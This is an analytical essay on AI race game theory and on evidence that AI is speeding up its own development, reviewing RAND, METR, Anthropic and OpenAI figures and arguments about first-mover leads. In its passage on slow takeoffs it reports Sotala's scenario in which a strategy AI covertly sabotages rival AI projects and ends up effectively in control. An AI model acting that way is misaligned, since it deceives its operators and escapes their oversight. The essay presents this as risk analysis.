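Some company leaders talk as if they were in a coordination game. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. Someone who thought they were in a prisoner's dilemma would want to keep going while the others paused. But neither man had to act on his answer, since nobody was pausing.

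Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Until it does, countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. If caution brings better interim returns than breaking ranks, it can survive even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, provided AGI is far enough away. With c = 10, the one-time gain from breaking ranks is 8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, an interim advantage of 0.9 per round is enough to keep both sides cautious. At a 50% chance, the advantage has to be 8. A speedup can therefore undermine restraint just by bringing AGI nearer, even if the prize and the danger stay the same. When c is above 18, the effect reverses, because the danger already discourages breaking ranks and matters more, relative to any interim gain from acceleration, as AGI gets closer.

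### When the danger grows with the prize

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the danger as independent of the rewards, and that a link between the two could change what the countries do. This is the model's most important limitation for the dispute over self-improvement, because a fast takeoff may raise both the danger and the rewards.

Suppose the danger is 20. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is 18, so mutual caution is stable. If AI research then speeds up and the value of finishing first rises from 100 to 160, the threshold becomes 0.3 × 120 = 36. Someone who leaves the danger at 20 will conclude that the country should now race, while someone who thinks the speedup also doubled the danger to 40 will conclude that mutual caution is still stable. They agree about the speedup and the prize, and they can't use the model to determine which figure for the danger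 is right.

Subtracting c from A also has a problem. The RAND model gives the whole prize to the country that finishes first and deducts the danger separately, but a country that loses control of its AGI doesn't get the prize. To reflect this, suppose instead that an AGI built by accelerating escapes control with probability r, leaving both countries with zero, and that there is no other penalty. With the original payoffs, a country that breaks ranks now expects 88 × (1 − r), compared with 70 for staying cautious, so it should hold back once r exceeds about 20%. If A rises to 160, that threshold rises to about 26%.

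A larger prize raises the tolerable risk only up to a limit. A cautious country facing a cautious rival has a 50% chance of finishing first, and accelerating raises that to 80%. If the risk of losing control is above 37.5%, the chance of finishing first and keeping control falls below 50%, and no prize is large enough to make acceleration worthwhile. This limits the first-mover argument only if the rival really is cautious, its slower path is safe, and its victory would be no worse than losing control of the AI. A government that would rather see an uncontrolled AI than a rival's victory would accept a higher risk.

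*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models speed as affecting both the prize and the danger. Competing labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A lab that devotes more finishes takeoff sooner, which improves its odds of winning the market but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of ability. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. When three labs race, takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

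The gap is so large because a racing lab needs a much larger cut in risk to accept delay than the labs would if they acted together. As a group, they would accept another month of delay if it lowered the accumulated risk over the whole takeoff by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset receiving their profits later. A racing lab would require a reduction of about 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the risk it creates and each month of delay makes it more likely to lose the market to a rival. Restraint by one lab also achieves much less than a common rule, because the other labs slow down only partway.

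The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose the assumed pace. These figures are therefore not forecasts. The assumptions about safety research are more informative. During takeoff, capability research becomes ten times as productive for a given amount of computing power, while safety knowledge grows at a constant monthly rate. The labs therefore learn a great deal about safety by waiting. If they learned nothing by waiting, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow them down. An AI that sped up safety research as much as capability research would also change the result, and would weaken the speed argument in *The Manhattan Trap*.

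Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make the relative speed of safety research an explicit part of the model. Two firms can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum of 1, and the level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the leading firm passes the safe level. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the disaster rate is constant above the safe level, and there are three cases:

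- If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a pace that keeps them safe.
- If it lies between that figure and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria, so what each firm expects of the other decides the outcome.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2 if safety advances at nine-tenths of the maximum speed of capabilities, and 0.5 and 1 if it advances at half that speed. When safety advances more slowly, firms that keep to its pace give up more growth, so the technology has to be more dangerous before they will hold back.

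If self-improvement speeds up capabilities and safety research doesn't keep up, the danger rises, but so does the amount of danger needed to make rivals stop. Growing danger alone may therefore not be enough to produce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for profit-seeking firms that ignore harm to everyone else, though they think it may also apply to the United States and China.

### Pausing together and pausing alone

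Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be in a country's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. A Belgian public research fund paid for the work. Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the institute gave feedback on drafts. Anyone can check the algebra, but these ties may have influenced the choice of assumptions and the paper's optimism about a moratorium.

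Each of two countries either races or pauses. The authors describe pausing as a halt that maximizes safety, but in their equations a country that pauses can still win. It is closer to a very careful program than to a complete stop. The letters here differ from the paper's, to avoid confusion with the RAND model:

- r is the chance that a winner that raced causes a disaster. A winner that paused causes none.
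- L is the cost of a disaster, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. L = 2 means that a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 losing safely is as good as winning.
- u is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The lower it is, the more reliably the faster country wins.
- k = r ÷ u is the boost in speed that a country gets by racing.

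Write q for a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, which is one-half if they are level. A country will keep to a mutual pause if

L ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − exp(−k)) × q − 1,

and it will pause even while its rival races if

L ≥ ((1 − r)W ÷ r) × (exp(k) − 1) × q − 1.

Suppose two countries are evenly matched, with W = 1, u = 0.1 and r = 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Under a mutual pause, each country has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A country that breaks the pause wins 82% of the time, and 15% of those wins end in disaster, so it has about a 70% chance of a safe win and a 12% chance of disaster. Breaking the pause therefore adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a safe win and 12 points to the chance of disaster. It stops being worthwhile once the harm from a disaster exceeds about 1.6 times the value of the prize.

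A country whose rival is already racing has a much worse choice. If it races too, it has a 42.5% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of disaster. If it pauses, its chance of a safe win falls to 18%, but the chance of disaster falls only to about 12%, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing lowers the chance of a safe win by 24 percentage points and the chance of disaster by less than 3, which is worthwhile only if a disaster is more than about 8.9 times as bad as the prize is good. When that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the countries are in a coordination game.

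The next table changes one assumption at a time, with the countries still level.

| Case | A mutual pause is stable above | Pausing alone pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage falls to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty rises to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Risk rises to 30% and buys extra speed | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| Risk rises to 30% with no extra speed | 0.3 | 3.1 |

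The two rows with a 30% risk bear most directly on self-improvement. Roussel and colleagues assume that a country gains speed in proportion to the safety it gives up, so doubling the risk also doubles the boost. A country that races against a paused rival then wins 95% of the time, up from 82%, but each win is twice as dangerous, so it has less reason to break a mutual pause. However, pausing alone now lowers the chance of disaster only from 30% to about 29%, because the rival will almost certainly win. If the race becomes more dangerous *without* becoming faster, pausing alone becomes more attractive.

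In this model, a more dangerous race always makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, but it can make pausing alone less attractive. Someone convinced that superintelligence is dangerous could therefore reasonably support an agreement to stop but oppose stopping without one.

A lead changes how bad a disaster must be before each country will pause. Suppose one country's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, with the other numbers as in the starting case. The leader will pause alone once a disaster is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, because it will probably win even if it is careful. The follower keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6, since cutting corners gives it a chance to catch up. Between those figures, a careful leader faces a reckless follower, a situation the paper calls "Subversion". Above 3.6, both pause. This gives some support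 to Aschenbrenner's view that a country should want a large lead so that it can be careful, but it also shows how the leader's caution can tempt a rival to gamble.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a serious danger. Much of their evidence consists of open letters, polls and summits from 2023 and 2024, some of which the Future of Life Institute organized or commissioned. But governments that take the danger more seriously can also value the prize more highly. In the model, a larger winner's advantage raises both thresholds, so a fast takeoff could cancel the effect of greater alarm.

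### Why states might race into a known danger

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) derives the Lowy Institute's "suicide region" from a model of two states that are about to deploy AGI. It uses ideas from real options theory, which economists use to work out when to make an irreversible investment.

Let V be the value of an aligned AGI, p the probability that it is aligned, D the cost of a disaster and K the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the two sides expect:

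- The state that deploys first gets pV − (1 − p)D − K.
- The state that comes second gets −(1 − p)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than K ÷ p, regardless of the size of the disaster. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V is greater than (K + (1 − p)D) ÷ p. The suicide region lies between those two values, where a state deploys first even though it expects a net loss.

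For example, let p = 0.8, D = 200 and K = 10. A state prefers to lead once V exceeds 12.5, but it expects to gain from deployment only if V exceeds 62.5. If V is 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each state wants to go first. If D doubles to 400, the lower threshold stays at 12.5, so the greater danger deters no state from racing. The upper threshold rises to 112.5, which widens the range in which states race against their own interest.

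Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to avoid the war, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back. But a state that refrains from deploying AGI may still suffer the disaster if its rival deploys it.

The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that somebody is about to deploy. If neither state in the example deployed, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing 10 or 40. Tan leaves this outcome out of the choice between leading and following because he assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate. Abraham and colleagues reach the same conclusion for that case, since in their model a country always accelerates if its rival does. Unlike Tan, they also ask whether two cautious countries could stay cautious. Tan's model therefore helps to explain why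 a race is hard to leave, but it does not show that states had to enter it or could not agree to stop.

The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys. In Roussel's model, a careful country has some chance of winning and preventing the disaster, so the harm from a disaster stays in the calculation and, if it is large enough, can justify pausing alone. Tan considers states that believe they are safer than their rivals, and finds that this belief makes them race harder the more they fear disaster. He does not work through the opposite case, in which a state thinks its rival is more careful. That state would have a reason to let its rival go first, and the reason would grow with the harm a disaster would do.

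The suicide region also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In the example, it would disappear if the losing state could count on about 44% of the value of an aligned AGI, because going first would gain a state too little. Tan suggests treaties that share the proceeds, but the region would also disappear without a treaty if superintelligence did not give its owner decisive power.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts similar behavior without a formal model. Officials may tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they believe that their rival will go ahead and that coming second would be about as bad as a disaster.

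Those beliefs may be wrong, and a long calendar lead could show a government that at least one of them is. Tan notes that a state no longer has to compare leading with following if it can confirm that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. It can instead ask whether deployment is worth the risk, and in the example with V = 50 it is not. The pressure to deploy returns as the rival gets closer.

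## Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

All of these models take the pace of AI progress as given, but the reports that might supply it measure different things. A company may find that AI does more of the work of building AI. It may find that research goes faster, so that one year brings progress that used to take two. Or it may find that each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which is the only one of the three findings that describes a self-sustaining takeoff.

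AI can automate one task in AI development without speeding up development overall, because another step may be the bottleneck. Removing that bottleneck would speed up development, but that speedup wouldn't necessarily lead to further ones. Much of the published evidence about AI is about its effect on individual tasks.

### The feedback condition

Software quality here means the amount of useful work a company gets from a fixed set of chips, and cumulative research effort means all the work anyone has put into improving that software. Suppose quality doubles r times whenever cumulative effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for quality to double.

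Now let AI supply all the effort. When quality doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per day. But the easy improvements have gone, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one. Each doubling of quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by

2 ÷ 2^(1/r) = 2^(1 − 1/r).

Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

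| r | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | Second doubling takes | Fifth doubling takes | A 32-fold improvement takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 14.3 months | 24 months | 87 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 1.41 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 34 months |

A loop with r = 1.2 sustains itself but speeds up only gradually, and one with r = 0.8 still makes software 32 times better in a little over seven years. The second doubling takes less than four months longer at r = 0.8 than at r = 1.2, so an observer with rough data could easily mistake one loop for the other.

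If r stays above 1, the doublings keep getting shorter and the equation reaches infinite quality on a definite date, a little over nine years from the start when r is 1.2. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. (Ord's r is an exponent equal to 2 − 1/r in the notation here, but the dividing line is 1 in both.) Ord explains that the equation treats improvements as taking effect continuously, whereas a company has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*.

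He illustrates its importance with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no factory can produce a new chip in less than three months, the doublings stop getting shorter at the fourth. Speed then doubles every three months, so growth is still very fast, but speed never becomes infinite.

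Ord thinks such a floor is likely, so he describes an explosion in phases. Human researchers set the pace at first. As AI takes over and shortens each generation, the growth rate climbs. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth settles at a fast but steady rate, and it eventually levels off as the system nears some limit. The self-feeding acceleration would be temporary in this account, but Ord does not find that reassuring, because even a tenfold speedup with no feedback would bring a decade of progress every year.

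### Ideas, experiments and chips

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the loop would soon run down, partly because good ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, provides the standard example: keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over the roughly four decades studied, though, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, so r for chip density was somewhere near 5. Harder ideas stop the loop only if the difficulty grows faster than the researchers' ability, which also grows when AI does the research.

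Thorstad's other main objection, that one slow step can hold back a whole process, is harder to answer. AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power. Suppose a company has a fixed supply of chips, and doubling its AI labor multiplies the pace of research by only 2^a, where a is less than 1, because the extra researchers have to share the same chips. The loop then accelerates only if a × r > 1. With r = 1.2, a must be above 0.83. If a is 0.5, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by 41%, and each doubling of quality takes about a quarter longer than the one before.

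Better software can loosen the limit that chips place on research, since a method that trains the same model on half the chips lets researchers run twice as many experiments. It helps less when an idea has to work at the largest scale before anyone can trust it. That scale keeps growing, and one test may occupy a large part of a company's chips even with better software.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, calls computing power a limiting factor that may matter more as other obstacles fall away. It also describes a small natural experiment from August, when OpenAI moved work on its Astra models into more restricted research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores) fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed chips went to other models. Researchers evidently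 had other experiments waiting, which fits the view that chips are scarce, but a company that has already paid for its chips will always try to keep them in use.

More chips would relieve the shortage, and AI might eventually help to make them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organization Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves only software. In the second, it also designs better chips, and in the third, it also builds the factories and machines that make them. The loops that include hardware can take AI further, but each cycle is slower. Ord estimates that one cycle can take seconds when an AI agent redesigns the software around itself, months when the goal is better initial training, and decades when the goal is a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. A takeoff lasting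 months would therefore have to come mainly from better software running on chips that already exist or soon will.

### What time horizons show

The best-known measurements are METR's time horizons, which Kinniment and colleagues now find are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best systems had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and public systems now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

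News reports give a four-month doubling time for METR's original chart, but that figure describes recent models. In a January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. At that rate horizons grow a little more than threefold a year, compared with tenfold at the new rate. The doubling time shortened in stages, from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, according to Greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

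One would expect a steeper curve if AI were speeding up AI research, but also if companies had found a productive new use for computing power, as they did with reinforcement learning. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A company can raise reinforcement learning from a small share of its computing power to a large one only once, so a speedup from that source may fade.

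The measurements also became very noisy as models became too capable for the tests. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the present doubling time, that interval spans about 13 months of progress. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often estimated how long they would take a person instead of timing one. The November update added longer tasks to address part of this problem.

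Adding longer tasks would not make the time horizon a measure of research speed. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. If a machine never fails, that average is infinite, but this shows only that the machine is reliable. Similarly, an AI with an infinite time horizon would complete every task of the kind METR sets but might still be poor at learning from few examples or having new ideas. METR has begun to test work that is harder to check. Models failed the evaluation-design task and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

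Naam's comparison with real work inside OpenAI and Google deserves some weight. The gap in level he finds is unsurprising, since real tasks are messier than test tasks and the companies score them differently. His finding about growth is more of a challenge. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than in extrapolations from METR's chart. If real tasks were merely harder by a constant factor, both would grow at the same rate. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, time horizons overstate how fast AI is becoming useful to researchers.

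### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. People at Anthropic still choose most of the goals, and they direct and review what Claude writes.

In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labor in the research organization. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. But running time measures input, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts the same as a day that leads to a discovery. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

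OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by how long they would have taken a person and left out those with uncertain outcomes. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty.

These are real tasks that researchers wanted done, so they are better evidence than a benchmark. But the researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and their choices change as agents improve. If they learn which tasks suit an agent, the success rate rises even when the agent gets no better. If they start handing over harder tasks, the rate can stay flat even though the agent has improved a lot. The success rate also doesn't show how much sooner the research is finished. That depends on how long people spend checking the work, how quickly they notice failures, and whether other work was waiting on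 the finished tasks.

### Whether research goes faster

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If coding was half of an engineer's job and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job gets only 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If coding was 90% of the job, the whole job gets 4.7 times faster.

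Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same logic to an eightfold rise in code. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, and that work took half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code produced. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work has also sped up, that it was a small part of the job to begin with, or that engineers now produce code that needs less of it. Anthropic gives examples of code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of work, because nobody would otherwise have done it.

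Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a similar survey, partly because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have judging how much AI helps them.

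Anthropic's code-optimization test avoids self-reports. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup in real training. But the test shows that AI can far outdo people at a research step when someone else has set the goal and the scoring method.

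Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step, which is harder to test. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The models are becoming useful for correcting researchers' wrong turns, but they would not yet improve on a researcher who is doing well.

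METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to measuring the pace of progress itself. According to Mowshowitz, it found that progress was twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the public case for a speedup uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Based on public models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos Preview, and no lasting change in speed. Including Anthropic's unreleased models weakens that argument and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

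The word "twice" is accurate only if a point on the index always represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. The progress of chess programs, for example, can correctly be described as roughly steady in rating points or as exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because ratings are logarithmic. The index's slope could likewise have doubled because points are easier to gain on that part of the scale. The doubling is good evidence that something changed after October 2025, but weaker evidence of how much.

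### Whether the speedup feeds on itself

Even if the twofold figure is exactly right and AI caused all of the speedup, we could not infer r from it. When AI takes over research from people, total effort rises and progress speeds up, whatever r is. Two companies with different values of r could therefore report the same speedup at first, and their paces would diverge only later. If AI then supplies all the effort on a fixed stock of chips, a company with r = 0.8 will be back at its old pace once its software has become 16 times better, while a company with r = 1.2 will have doubled its pace again by the time its software is 64 times better.

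Ord argues more generally that, unless one assumes a particular formula for growth, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because slow growth can give way to much faster growth later. Returns above the threshold are evidence for an explosion and returns below it are evidence against one, but neither is conclusive. The measurements are also noisy, and near the threshold a small error is enough to reverse the forecast. Even if monthly growth climbs from 10% to 20% to 30%, the curve may never become vertical. Ord recommends tracking how the returns change over time, and how quickly and how far companies can shorten the generation time, which he suggests they should have to report.

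METR looked for bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. By Mowshowitz's account it saw none, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic had already reported in June that one bottleneck was human code review, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. A company can remove that bottleneck by letting AI review the code, with some loss of human oversight, but a chip shortage is harder to fix.

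### Smooth or sudden, and at what cost in computing power

Even a confirmed doubling of the pace of AI development would be consistent with both the first-mover and the suicide-race readings. Knowing two more specific facts about the speedup would help more in deciding between them.

One question is whether AI ability rises smoothly or in jumps. If it rises in many small steps, developers can find and fix a fault in a weak system before they build a strong one, provided the steps do not follow too quickly. After one or two large jumps, tests on the weaker system may reveal little about the stronger one. Ord lists this among the dangers of self-improvement, since larger jumps between releases would keep society from learning from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. Sudden progress supports both the suicide-race reading's claim about control and the first-mover reading's claim that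 a short head start can be decisive, so the evidence on jumps has to be combined with evidence about the size of the lead.

AI progress has been mostly smooth so far. Greenblatt observed in August 2025 that much larger training runs had brought somewhat faster progress than before, but no very large jump. Mythos Preview may have been an exception. Progress can also look smoother to a company that tests a series of unreleased models than to the public, which gets only some of them.

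It also matters whether progress needs ever more computing power. If it does, takeoff is limited by how fast companies can obtain chips and electricity, which governments can count and withhold. Amodei's plan to slow rivals with chip controls and use the time for safety is then more likely to work. If better software is enough, a takeoff could run on chips that companies already own. It would be harder to detect and leave less time to respond, and chip controls would do less to hold a rival back.

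METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) offers a way to separate progress due to better methods from progress due to more computing power. It measures the advance from one model to the next in *effective compute*, the factor by which a company would have had to increase its computing power to get the same improvement without any new methods. On this measure, a threefold acceleration means two years bring as large a relative increase as the six years from 2018 to 2024. If a new model represents a hundredfold increase in effective compute and its developer used ten times as much actual computing power, better methods account for the remaining factor of ten. If that factor did not shrink from one generation to the next while actual computing power stayed flat and the time between generations fell, it would be strong evidence of a self-improvement loop that runs on software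 alone. If it shrank whenever the supply of new chips slowed, computing power would be the more likely driver. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on training compute during its assessment, but the public has only the redacted version.

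## Testing whether faster progress widens the leader's lead

Faster progress helps the leading country dominate a rival only if the rival falls further behind. If both speed up equally, the leader reaches superintelligence sooner, but its rival follows close behind. The first-mover argument depends on small leads growing, and researchers can check this against data.

### Takeoff length and the usual gap between rivals

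In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of takeoff with the usual gap between rival projects. He estimated that gap partly from races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, while the United States sent a person into space a month after the Soviet Union. According to Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7*, leading projects were usually a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of that size would last through a takeoff of weeks but not one of decades.

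Between those extremes, a lead shorter than the takeoff can still be decisive if most of the progress comes at the end. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that lasts a year and a leader that starts six months early, so the two projects overlap for half a year. Suppose the first nine months are fairly slow and the last three are explosive, because by then the AI does most of the work of improving itself. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months in and still three months from the explosive phase.

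### Can a slow takeoff produce a decisive lead?

Paul Christiano doubted that any small group could pull so far ahead. In a passage he wrote for Grace's summary, he argued that a group with a technological advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. The leading AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so they would need a smaller but still very large increase.

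Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, replied in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, he argued, a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to conquer the world. Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead is between four months and three years, and leads of that length are common in technology today. He argued that a project could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries, because investors will fund an AI company through years of losses. He also did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over, even in a slow takeoff.

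A few months later, Kokotajlo wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents public discoveries that every project can use. If most of the leader's progress comes from them, keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been in the twentieth century to stretch a three-year lead to thirty.

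Kokotajlo still believes a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. But if the lead a country has and the lead it needs both shrink tenfold, the country is no closer to dominance than before. He thinks one company could still achieve dominance if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of takeoff. He also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power, unlike a company, could pull ahead and win a war easily.

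Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, describes a different slow route in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016). Companies give tasks to machines because machines are cheaper and make fewer errors, then upgrade them and hand over more until AI systems run large parts of society. The AI gains an advantage over people, and no country need gain one over another. One scenario in Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) includes both kinds of advantage. Google follows the advice of a strategy AI and becomes too powerful for society to stop, while code the AI wrote quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects. Google ends up dominant, but the AI is effectively in charge. A slow takeoff could therefore give one project a decisive lead without giving its owners control of it.

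### Months ahead and times better

A simple formula links the calendar lead, in months, to the capability lead, in how many times better the leader's systems are. If both sides' ability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, then

capability lead = 2^(L ÷ d).

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a leader three months ahead has a time horizon about 1.8 times the follower's. Suppose self-improvement then cuts the leader's doubling time to one month. The table shows the lead six months later, both in months and as a ratio, depending on when the follower speeds up.

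| When the follower speeds up | Calendar lead | Capability lead |
|---|---|---|
| At the same moment as the leader | 0.8 months | 1.8 times |
| Three months later, on reaching the same ability | 3 months | 8 times |
| Not at all | 19 months | 36 times |

If each project relies on its own AI to do research, the follower speeds up three months after the leader, once its own AI is good enough. If the speedup comes from something both projects share, such as a published method, they speed up together. If the follower lacks something essential, most likely chips, it may not speed up at all.

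A report that the leader is now moving much faster fits all three rows. Distinguishing the first two requires knowing whether the lag in months or the gap in ability stays constant.

Whether faster progress widens the lead also determines which safety measures a leader can take without falling behind. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) distinguishes pausing to work on control from using a safeguard that makes the AI less effective. Suppose a safeguard halves a system's ability. At today's doubling time, that sets the leader back 3.6 months, which is more than a three-month lead. If the doubling time falls to one month and the lead stays at three, the leader can use the safeguard and still be two months ahead. But if the lead shrinks to 0.8 months, either the safeguard or a one-month pause would put the leader behind.

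These factors are ratios of task lengths, not of power. If the leader's AI can complete 27-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, the AI of a follower 1.8 times behind can complete 15-hour tasks at the same rate. If breaking into a well-defended network is a 20-hour task, the leader has a weapon that the follower mostly lacks. If it is a 10-hour task, both have the weapon. Sotala adds that how capable an AI must be to become dangerous depends on the other side's defenses. A country can also make up for weaker systems by running more copies of them.

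### How far behind the followers are

Outsiders can't compare AI companies' best systems directly, so researchers compare *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies offer only as a service. This comparison is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

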